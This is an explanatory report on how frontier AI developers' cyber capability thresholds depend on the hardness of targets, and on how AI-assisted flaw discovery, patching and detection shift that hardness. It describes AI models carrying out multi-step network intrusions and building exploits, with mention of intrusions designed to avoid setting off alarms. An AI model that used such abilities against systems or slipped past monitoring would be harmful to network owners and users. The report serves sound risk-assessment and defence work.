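# How defenders' use of AI changes the target hardness that AI cyber capability thresholds rely on

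## Capability thresholds and the hardness of targets

The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish rules about how much hacking ability a model may have before they take extra precautions. Under several of these rules, the company strengthens its safeguards when a model can break into well-protected computer systems. The people who protect those systems now also use AI to find and repair software flaws and to watch networks for intruders, so a system that counted as well protected in 2025 may look ordinary a few years later. As protection improves, a model may need more hacking ability to reach the same threshold.

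### What a threshold is for

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its models for abilities that could lead to severe harm, and what it will do if it finds them. Frontier models are the most capable of their day. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said a model needs stronger safeguards. Companies began setting thresholds voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now obliges large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe the thresholds they use for catastrophic risks.

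OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two levels of cybersecurity capability, High and Critical. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a warning sign. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, for instance by human experts. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, which can include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how customers use it, and limiting access to trusted customers. The requirements for the Critical level apply earlier, during development, which OpenAI undertakes to halt until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard. The framework addresses severe harms, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds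 of billions of dollars.

By the time OpenAI first rated a model Critical, in September 2026, it had already delayed parts of that model's development and release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Defenders wait for a tool that would have helped them if a threshold is set too low, but setting it too high means a dangerous model is released with weak safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its 2025 framework.

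The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, compared ways for developers to set thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A threshold could be based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on risk, meaning the likelihood and size of the harm, which nobody can estimate reliably. Most developers have settled on capability, which is a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to estimate than risk. Specifying well-protected targets brings a capability threshold closer to risk, because it ties the model's ability to something an attacker might want to do. It also makes the threshold depend on how secure other people's computers are.

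### Why ability and risk differ

The same AI model can do great harm to one organisation and none to another. The harm depends on who has access to the model, what they want and, most relevant here, how well the target is defended.

In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, could attack a simulated company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an attack of 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. No earlier model had finished it. But the simulated network had no staff defending it and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.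 The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but that the test could not settle whether it could attack well-defended ones. The result is substantial evidence of ability, but it leaves open the most important quantity for risk, which is how many real networks resemble the simulated one.

Results also vary when testers change the targets and keep the model the same. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that OpenAI's model solved 63% of the challenges in the easiest group and none in the hardest.

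Some frameworks acknowledge the gap in their definitions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". These are chiefly Google's own measures, such as safety training and monitoring, and Google may wait until a model reaches the level to choose them in light of the threats at that time. Whether the level itself should also change with the threats is a separate and harder question.

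### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A hypothetical furniture company can illustrate the security terms. Its online shop runs on a web server, a computer that answers requests from customers' browsers, and the server uses another firm's software to resize photographs. Because a programmer at that firm made a mistake, the software writes data to the wrong part of memory if someone uploads a photograph with a false size written into the file.

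The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. Official definitions are often broader. Several definitions under *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also cover weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls. If the shop's administrators all share one password, that is a vulnerability in this broader sense, which a software update would not fix.

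On 1 March an attacker works out how to build a photograph that makes the server run the attacker's commands. This is an exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability to gain access or control. The software firm does not yet know about the mistake and has published no fix, so the vulnerability is a zero-day, meaning that no fix is available when someone finds or uses it. On 10 March a researcher reports the problem, and on 20 March the firm publishes a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. The shop's server remains vulnerable until 9 April, when its administrators install the patch after noticing it, checking that it does not break the checkout page, and finding a quiet hour to restart the machine.

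The exposure window is the time between the first working exploit and the installation of the patch on a given system. This shop's window lasted 39 days, and the software firm was responsible for only the first 19. A competitor with the same software installed the patch on 21 March and had a window of 20 days.

Suppose the attacker did get in on 2 April. The outcome then depends on security operations, the continuous work of watching systems, investigating alerts and responding to intrusions. A monitoring program flags that the photograph software has started issuing commands at three in the morning. If an analyst sees the alert, disconnects the server and rebuilds it from a clean copy before the attacker reaches the customer database, the attack largely fails even though the exploit worked. If nobody reads the alert until Monday, the patch of 9 April comes too late to prevent the damage.

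Target hardness is how much skill, time and money an attacker needs to break into a given system. A hardened target is one that is well protected. How well is unclear because, as the Frontier Model Forum observed, developers who use "hardened" or "patched" in their thresholds have little agreement on what counts as best security practice.

### The three parts of hardness

The furniture shop's hardness had three parts: how many usable flaws its software contained, how soon someone installed the fixes, and how well the defenders noticed and stopped an intruder. AI can change each part without changing the others. These parts roughly match how defenders organise their work. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, published with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), presents system hardening and threat detection as separate uses of AI.

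Each part of a target's hardness depends on different people. The number of flaws in software depends mostly on its developers, and a single fix from them can protect every customer who installs it. Each organisation has to install the fix itself, which can be hampered by old equipment, fear of downtime and staff shortages. Detection depends on what an organisation records about its network and whether anyone is available to respond at night. An AI system that excels at reading source code does not directly help with installation or detection.

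Suppose twelve usable flaws a year turn up in the shop's software at random times, and each stays open on the server for 20 days. The average number of open flaws at any moment is then 12 × 20 ÷ 365, or about 0.66, and the chance that at least one is open is 1 − e^(−0.66), or about 48%. If AI helps the software firm halve the number of flaws, the chance falls to 28%. Halving the installation delay, so that each flaw stays open for 10 days, has the same effect. If the shop changes neither but learns to stop half of all intruders before they do damage, an attacker who tries at a random moment succeeds about 24% of the time.

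The numbers are invented, and real flaws differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. Still, the example shows that losses in one area can cancel gains in another. If the shop has half as many flaws but each stays open twice as long, it is back at 48%. The result also depends heavily on how long the attacker can keep trying. An attacker who can try all year will almost certainly find an opening whether there are twelve flaws or six, so the shop gains far more from detection than from halving the number of flaws. AI makes long campaigns less expensive because attackers don't have to pay people to keep trying.

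Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, draw on earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe to argue that more searching for flaws can eventually favour the defender. When both sides search lightly, the attacker has the advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. But any fixed piece of software contains a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough could in principle find them all, and the advantage passes to the defender when both sides search hard. AI makes searching easier for everyone and might bring well-funded software to that point. The argument is weaker for software that keeps changing. Murphy and Stone note that companies keep adding features and changing code, and that even a repair can introduce a new flaw.

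Finally, hardness can fall even when a system doesn't change, because it is defined by what an attacker needs, and an AI model can supply skill that the attacker would otherwise have to have. The NCSC, in its assessment of the AI cyber threat to 2027, saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by that year if defences lagged or did not change. Defenders may therefore have to improve their defences to remain as hard a target as before.

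### Two claims to test

One claim is that a threshold written with certain targets in mind may no longer mark the intended degree of danger once those targets become better defended. How it fails depends on whether its baseline is fixed or moving. A fixed baseline is tied to the targets or tools of a stated date. OpenAI uses one when it asks whether a harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about with existing tools, for example those available as of 2021. If the baseline for targets is fixed, a model could cross the threshold by defeating systems that hardly anyone still runs. A moving baseline follows whatever counts as well protected at the time of the test, so the threshold rises with the best defences. A model could then stay below it while being able to break into every system whose defences have not kept up. Many thresholds are written without specifying which kind of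 baseline they use, and a reader cannot always infer it from a word like "hardened".

How serious either error is depends on the other claim, that defences improve unevenly, with large organisations hardening quickly and small ones falling behind. Murphy and Stone, who make this claim most clearly, call organisations "leading-edge" if they take cyber risk seriously and have the means to act on it. "Trailing-edge" organisations invest little in security, rely on old software and patch slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. They argue that many trailing-edge firms have escaped harm because skilled attackers were scarce and had better uses for their time. Cheap automated attacks would remove that protection, and with exploits developed faster, even catching up with today's leading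 defenders would not be enough.

However, an organisation's size is only a rough guide to whether it is leading or trailing. Murphy and Stone distinguish the two by willingness and capacity, and size guarantees neither. They mention the 2023 breach of Microsoft by attackers affiliated with the Chinese government, which a US government review blamed in part on an "inadequate" security culture. A small furniture shop that rents its web server from a large cloud provider, meanwhile, gets some of that provider's security, though the shop still has to look after any software it has added. Before anyone can say what a threshold based on "hardened" targets measures, they need separate evidence on which organisations harden in each of the three parts (flaws, patches and detection).

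## What the published thresholds mean by a hardened target

OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta have all written cyber thresholds that depend on how strong the target's defences are. Other developers name no level of protection. The Frontier Model Forum collected the wordings of six members as they stood in January 2026. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, also covers G42, an Emirati technology company, and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models. Since January, two of the documents have changed. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, and Meta announced a new framework in April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

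| Developer and date of wording | What the model can do at the threshold | Protection of the target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Automate whole operations, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | "reasonably hardened targets" for whole operations; none for vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Develop zero-day exploits without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a general goal | "many hardened real-world critical systems" for exploits; "hardened targets" for novel attacks |
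| Microsoft, Critical (as of January 2026) | Help a low-skilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or help a well-resourced expert with novel strategies | None for the low-skilled attacker; "hardened targets" for the expert |
| Meta (until April 2026) | Take over a company network from start to finish, or find and exploit critical zero-days | "Fully patched" network; popular software built to best practice |
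| Meta (from April 2026) | Contribute substantially to a very damaging break-in, or find and exploit critical zero-days | Security "typical for that class of environment"; none beyond "current popular software" |
| Magic (2024) | Cut an expert's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold | None |
| G42 (2025) | Automate powerful operations that could cause critical damage | "unsecured or secured targets" |
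| Amazon (as of January 2026) | Help a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit new, high-value vulnerabilities | None |
| Google (as of January 2026) | Add to the expected harm from high-impact attacks, at severe scale | None |
| Anthropic (until February 2026) | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |

OpenAI's wording may change soon, since the company promised to revise it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but that wording was in force when OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical.

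### "Hardened"

OpenAI does not define "hardened" or explain how much "reasonably" weakens it. When OpenAI announced Astra's rating, it paraphrased the Critical threshold with the words "well-protected systems", which it does not define either.

With a fixed baseline, "hardened" would mean as well protected as good systems were in April 2025, when OpenAI published the wording. A tester could keep a browser and an operating system from that month and test every later model against them. With a moving baseline, the tester would need current versions each time, and a model that succeeded in 2025 might fail in 2027 without having lost any ability.

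The wording gives some support to both readings. "Real-world", in the Critical threshold, favours the moving reading, since a browser version that everyone has replaced is hardly a real-world critical system. The High threshold refers to a model that removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. If "existing" means existing at the time of the test, then once one widely available model has removed a bottleneck, an equally dangerous later model might not meet that part of the definition. OpenAI is unlikely to have intended that, so "existing" more plausibly refers to the conditions of 2025. A developer could reasonably combine the two readings by testing against current systems and comparing with the attack methods of 2025, but OpenAI does not specify this.

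The same words can also describe different abilities. Microsoft and OpenAI both use "hardened targets" at their Critical levels, but Microsoft's describes a model that helps a well-resourced expert, whereas OpenAI's describes one that devises and executes the attack itself, given only a general goal. An expert can fill in the steps that a model gets wrong, so a much weaker model could meet Microsoft's condition on the same target. Jackson and colleagues criticise thresholds for omitting such details, because a statement that a model can automate attacks on hardened targets means little unless it specifies whether a novice or an expert is using the model.

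OpenAI has also described its High threshold differently from the framework. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) defines it as the ability to develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. This description is stricter about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, because the framework doesn't specify how well protected the targets must be. It is looser about whole operations, because it counts assistance, while the framework expects the model to automate them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, had objected to the emphasis on automation because AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it could replace them. It also called the High threshold "pretty vague". The framework does leave room for assistance, since it introduces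 automation with the word "including", but a reader who had only OpenAI's later description would place the threshold differently.

### "Fully patched" and "typical"

Meta's earlier framework used the phrase "fully patched", a standard that changes whenever software makers release new patches. A system is fully patched when its administrators have installed every patch released for its software. The furniture shop's photograph software was fully patched on 19 March because the software firm had not yet released the fix. When the fix came out on 20 March, the software was no longer fully patched, although nothing on the server had changed. Anyone who wanted a constant baseline would have to add a date, such as "fully patched as of March 2025", and would then be testing models on a system with many publicly known flaws.

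Patching is only one part of hardness. Meta's description also includes multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and "state of the art security best practices". The Frontier Model Forum found little agreement about best practice and suggested that the industry might need to settle what "state of the art" security means. Until it does, two testers could build different networks and both claim to have followed Meta's description.

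The other relevant threshold in Meta's earlier framework required the model to find and exploit critical zero-days in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them". Suppose a model needs five days to find a flaw and build a working exploit. It would meet the threshold if defenders need thirty days, but not if they use AI and need only two. The result also depends on whose work counts as patching. In the shop's case, the software firm finished on 20 March and the shop itself on 9 April.

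Meta paired this race with a steadier measure, which required that the flaws would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. A month of expert work is close to a fixed baseline as long as the experts work without AI. If they can use the AI tools available at the time, a flaw that took a month to find in 2025 could take an afternoon in 2027.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* keeps the month of expert work but drops the race and the phrase "fully patched". The target is now an environment whose security practices are "typical for that class of environment", and the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The word "hardened" now appears only in an example of a relevant ability, running intrusions in "hardened enterprise scale environments" without setting off alarms.

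The "typical" baseline also changes over time, but it follows the middle of each group of organisations, whereas "best practice" follows the leaders. If large banks harden quickly and regional hospitals do not, a best-practice threshold would rise with the banks. Under Meta's new wording, the standard for hospitals would stay low, so a model could reach the threshold by enabling a sufficiently damaging attack on an ordinary hospital. The new wording is an improvement if hardening is uneven, though many hospitals will be less secure than the typical one, and Meta does not specify how finely it divides organisations into classes.

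Meta argues that a framework built on catastrophic outcomes lasts longer because those outcomes are "more stable and enduring" than the abilities of any particular model. The outcomes are stable, but the ability needed to cause one, such as a ruinous theft, depends on the victim's defences. Meta will therefore have to keep reassessing which abilities matter, and it commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

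### Harder targets and better tools

Magic's threshold uses a ratio instead of describing the target. A model reaches it when an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days, or of breaking critical infrastructure, falls at least tenfold. The ratio depends on the starting cost, but Magic's wording, as Jackson and colleagues give it, includes no date for that cost.

The starting cost can rise because targets become harder, or fall because attackers' tools other than the new model improve. The following figures are invented and use 2024 as the date for the fixed baseline.

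| Situation | Cost without the model | Cost with the model | Reduction from the current cost | Reduction from the 2024 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Targets become harder | $3,000,000 | $300,000 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Attackers' other tools improve | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 times | 10 times |

If targets become harder and the cost of an attack triples both with and without the model, the model still crosses the threshold when measured against current costs, even though attacks have become more expensive. It falls short when measured against the 2024 cost. Better tools have the opposite effect. If attackers can do for $200,000 what used to cost them $1 million, a model measured against current costs looks harmless because it only halves the price.

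A developer's report that a model is below the threshold may therefore be good or bad news. The model may have fallen short because targets have improved, if the threshold uses the 2024 baseline, or because dangerous tools are already widespread, if it uses a current one.

The two changes will often happen together. The Frontier Model Forum observes that "an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice". If thousands of companies use an AI system to find flaws in their own software, that software becomes harder to attack, but attackers who can obtain the same system also gain a better tool. In the table, hardening raises both costs in proportion, but this won't always happen. If defenders search with the same model as the attackers, they may remove the flaws that the model finds most easily, which would raise the cost of attacking with the model more than the cost of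 attacking without it.

Another part of Magic's threshold does not use a ratio. It describes an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months, and $1 million on computing, and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. This is close to a direct measure of target hardness in skill, time and money. Improvements in other attackers' tools do not make the condition harder to meet. It can still become harder to meet, because infrastructure operators may strengthen their systems, or easier, because $1 million is likely to buy more computing each year.

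Amazon's threshold is the most sensitive to changes in available tools. The model must offer a "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so every capable tool that others publish raises the capability that Amazon's own model would need to count as dangerous. Amazon does not specify how well protected a target must be, but defenders still affect whether a model meets the threshold, because a vulnerability they have already found and fixed is neither new nor of high value.

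The other thresholds that don't state a level of protection also depend on how well targets are defended. Google's version 3.0 wording, from 2025, refers to "additional expected harm", and a given ability causes less harm when its likely victims are better defended. Anthropic's earlier wording mentioned "hard-to-detect network intrusions", and how hard an intrusion is to detect depends on the people and programs watching the network. The Frontier Model Forum found "zero-day" in nearly every company's thresholds, and what counts as a zero-day changes too, because a flaw stops being one when a fix becomes available. G42's threshold comes closest to being independent of protection because it covers both secured and unsecured targets, but an attack must still be capable of causing critical damage.

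The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets out four thresholds, for known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None is a threshold for hacking. Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework with risk tiers for AI-enabled cyber offences.

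### Thresholds with a date

Some developers do fix a baseline for other dangers. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the "baseline of tools available in 2021". A tester therefore compares the new model with the search engines and textbooks of 2021, so five years of progress in chatbots does not make the model's help look smaller. In a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic similarly compares the model's help with what a team could achieve in a world with "only" the best AI models of 2023.

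OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement also contain dates. At the High level, a model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable assistant, relative to those researchers' "2024 baseline". Cybersecurity is the only one of the framework's three tracked categories whose thresholds contain no date. The "net new" test, with its example of 2021, applies to cybersecurity too, but OpenAI uses it to decide which dangers to track, not whether a particular model has reached High or Critical.

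Copying the date from biology would solve only half of the problem. The biological threshold is about making a weapon, and making a known pathogen does not become harder when hospitals improve. A hacking threshold concerns the target as well as the tools. A developer could compare a model with the attack tools of 2021 but test it on the systems of 2027, which would leave the targets without a fixed baseline. Under Meta's new framework, the attack must take significantly less money or time than would be feasible "within the ecosystem absent Frontier AI capabilities". This clearly removes frontier AI from the attacker's side of the comparison, but it is unclear whether it also removes the AI that defenders used to strengthen the target. The answer could considerably change the estimated money or time an attack would take.

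A threshold that specifies a date can still be ambiguous in other ways. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), a threshold for automated research once referred to AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean a doubling in either the rate at which AI capabilities improved or researchers' productivity, so Anthropic had to explain what it was measuring.

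### Vague words and rising comparisons

Jackson and colleagues object that developers use qualifiers such as "meaningful", "material", "significant" and "reasonably" without defining them. They warn that such malleable terms could produce "ever-shifting thresholds" as AI improves. Even if tools and targets stay the same, a threshold can move because a company interprets it differently. "Hardened" is particularly open to reinterpretation because, once a model has broken into a system, it is tempting to conclude that the system was not properly hardened.

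The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the companies, concedes that the ambiguity of "significant" leaves developers to use their own judgement and makes their results harder to compare. But vague wording has not always led to lenient judgements. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and began to restrict work on the model, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had reached that level. This also partly answers another criticism from Jackson and colleagues, that thresholds treat danger as a yes-or-no matter when the evidence only supports probabilities, because OpenAI acted on a probability even though its threshold does not include one. Outsiders still cannot tell from the word "hardened" whether an earlier model that OpenAI rated High, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, should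 already have counted as Critical.

The Berkeley paper's criticism of baselines is the most serious. Jackson and colleagues argue that most frameworks measure a new model's contribution against the AI systems people can already use, rather than against what people could do without AI. Citing Alaga and Chen, they conclude that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a halving of attack costs, and each new model makes attacks 30% cheaper than the last. No model reaches the threshold, but after four releases an attack costs 24% of what it did at the start.

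It is reasonable to compare a model with the tools already available, because restricting a new model prevents little additional harm if anyone can download an equally capable one. That comparison helps show what one release will change. A baseline without AI, or one with an early date, is much better for detecting whether hacking as a whole has become dangerously easy, since a comparison with current tools is likely to miss this.

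Jackson and colleagues also thought that companies were paying too much attention to spectacular attacks. Their example, in January 2026, was an AI completely taking over Meta's fully patched company network, which they described as a low-probability event. AI has since advanced quickly, and by September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical after it broke into a hardened browser and operating system, though that is a different task from taking over a whole company. Jackson and colleagues' concern about ordinary attacks has held up better, since a model could make familiar attacks on trailing-edge firms far more common without defeating a hardened target.

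## How AI-assisted flaw discovery and repair changes software

Fixing flaws can make a "hardened" browser harder to break into, because each fix removes something an attacker might have used. How much the fixes help depends on how many flaws remain and how easily attackers can find them. Mozilla fixed 258 security flaws in Firefox in all of 2025 and 423 in April 2026 alone, according to monthly figures that Willison (2026) took from a Mozilla chart. AI models found about four in five of the April flaws.

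### From a suspicious line of code to a patch

For example, an AI system reads the source code of the furniture shop's photograph software and flags a place where the program relies on the size written into a file without checking it. It then creates a photograph file with a false size and runs the program on it. If the program writes to the wrong part of memory, a monitoring tool reports the error, which confirms the flaw. The system ranks the flaw as serious because anyone who can upload a photograph can trigger it, and it proposes a patch that rejects impossible sizes. Tests check that the file no longer causes the error and that the program still handles ordinary photographs correctly. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the software, then reviews the patch and releases it.

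Google's Big Sleep searches for flaws and its CodeMender writes patches, while OpenAI's Aardvark does both. Mozilla has described its own system in the most detail. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that early experiments with models such as GPT-4 produced too many false alarms to be practical, because the models only read the code. In 2026, Mozilla's engineers gave newer models a harness, a program that lets a model take actions and see the results. The models could then build and run test cases, and the harness could discard any suspected bug that the test did not reproduce. Mozilla ran many copies at once, each searching a single file. Each copy was essentially told that this part of the code contained a bug and asked to find it and build a test case.

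The engineers also needed software to remove duplicates, track each flaw and pass it to the right person. Mozilla considers this software specific to each project, so another team could reuse the harness but would have to build much of the rest itself.

Confirmation works best for memory errors, because they make a program fail in ways that a monitoring tool recognises. Logic flaws, which break the software's own rules, rarely cause such failures, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). One in Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, let an attacker skip the login and gain an administrator's permissions. The paper compares four ways of using language models to find logic flaws, and the simplest methods worked best. AI can therefore find logic flaws too, but if it finds memory errors more easily, logic flaws will make up a growing share of the flaws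 that remain.

Ranking flaws by severity is less reliable than confirming them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Mozilla gives a high rating to any crash with symptoms that are often dangerous, without trying to determine whether an attacker could exploit it, and uses the time saved to fix more flaws. Of the 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found for the Firefox 150 release, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low.

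Even a high-rated flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox. The browser runs each website's code in a sandbox, a process with few permissions, so an attacker generally needs one flaw to take control inside the sandbox and another to get out. Mozilla's 271 fixes closed far fewer than 271 complete routes into the browser, although a single fix can break several chains of flaws at once.

### Where the work piles up

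Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they can secure their software. About 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic concluded that the limit on progress had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and patching them.

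Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, supports this conclusion. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for each step on a dashboard, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) recorded the figures as of May.

| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
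| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws by November, because reviewers must reproduce each one, judge its severity and write a report. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Patching adds a further delay. Maintainers had fixed 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number still unfixed nearly tripled between those months, from 1,499 to 4,458.

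The backlog may have grown even more than this. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November totals exclude many duplicate reports, which the May totals may still have included. On the other hand, Anthropic misses some patches because maintainers release them without an announcement. Neither correction is likely to change the overall conclusion.

Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design the fixes.

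The reliability of the counts is disputed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found it suspicious that so few flaws had been patched by June, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. His objection is now weaker for open-source software, because Anthropic has since published many individual flaws and the number of patches has grown more than sixfold. It still applies to the partners' ten thousand flaws, which Anthropic announced without a comparable breakdown.

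In September, Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, questioned whether more than 90% of the reviewed flaws were real, because so many had been withdrawn. Anthropic's list of individual flaws showed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while the dashboard gave 421 as patched. However, Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits its details and a new entry replaces it, so a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false alarm. The rate also includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. It therefore measures how often the models describe a real bug, and overstates how often they give a maintainer something new and worth fixing. The developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview, one of which was a vulnerability.

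Organisations that repair their own code have patched flaws much faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers working on their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. At Mozilla, more than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort. AI discovery will therefore tend to raise the hardness of software from well-staffed organisations first, even if the same model finds flaws equally well in all software.

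### When more searching helps attackers, and when it helps defenders

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) sets out the model behind Murphy and Stone's point that more searching can eventually favour defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with probability *a*, defenders find and fix each one with probability *d*, and the two searches are independent. On average, attackers find 100 × *a* flaws, and a fraction 1 − *d* of these are still open, so they can use 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*).

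| Attackers find (*a*) | Defenders find and fix (*d*) | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 |

When attackers and defenders both go from finding 10% of the flaws to finding 50%, the attackers' supply of usable flaws rises from 9 to 25. When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra searching gives the attackers more flaws that the defenders have missed. The supply peaks when each side finds half of the flaws, and it falls back to 9 when both find 90%.

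Garfinkel and Dafoe write the same relationship in terms of effort. If *N* is the number of flaws, and *A* and *D* are the efforts of the two sides, measured in the number of flaws each would expect to find, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) ÷ *N*.

The minimums are needed because nobody can find more flaws than exist. Setting *a* = *A* ÷ *N* and *d* = *D* ÷ *N* gives the simpler version.

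The model also accounts for an older argument, made by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, that defenders waste their time looking for flaws. He argued that an attacker is unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender finds, so fixing it barely reduces the attacker's supply. If a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the attacker can expect to keep 99 of its 100. The argument is right as long as both sides find only a tiny share of the flaws, but AI could make that share large.

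In the example, a flaw counts toward *d* only if defenders have fixed it as well as found it. Suppose that attackers and defenders each use a model that finds 90% of the flaws, but that defenders have so far fixed only 12% of what they found, the share of reported flaws that open-source maintainers had patched by November. Then *d* is about 0.11 and attackers have 80 usable flaws, which is much worse than the 9 they have when both sides search lightly. The 12% should rise as maintainers work through their reports, so the figure describes a temporary period of danger. How long it lasts depends more on repair than on better search.

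US experts reached a compatible view in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). They expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, but think it could later give defenders a fundamentally stronger position if investment and coordination are sustained. They argue that AI can shorten attackers' work, such as reconnaissance and the search for flaws, more easily than defensive work such as validating alerts and installing patches, which requires teams to coordinate and avoid breaking things. This is a reason to doubt that both sides' effectiveness will grow equally. Murphy and Stone add that defenders benefit in the model only if companies invest in defence. If *d* stays at zero, every improvement in the attackers' search gives them more usable flaws.

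### New code, faulty patches and shared discoveries

Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model leaves out the flaws that developers keep adding. Suppose a company's new code adds 20 flaws a year, and the company removes half of all the flaws present each year. The total eventually settles at 40 flaws before each year's search and 20 after it. If the company removes 90% instead, the total before each search falls to 22. But if it also uses AI to write three times as much code of the same quality, that total rises to 67, which is more than the original 40. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they find a large majority of their flaws and do so faster than new ones appear.

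If defenders fix 90 of 100 flaws but one patch in ten introduces a new flaw, 19 flaws remain instead of 10. Attackers who find 90% of those would have about 17 to use, nearly twice the 9 in the original example. A team that rushes out AI-written patches to clear its backlog may therefore undo part of its gains, so testing the patches matters as much as finding the flaws.

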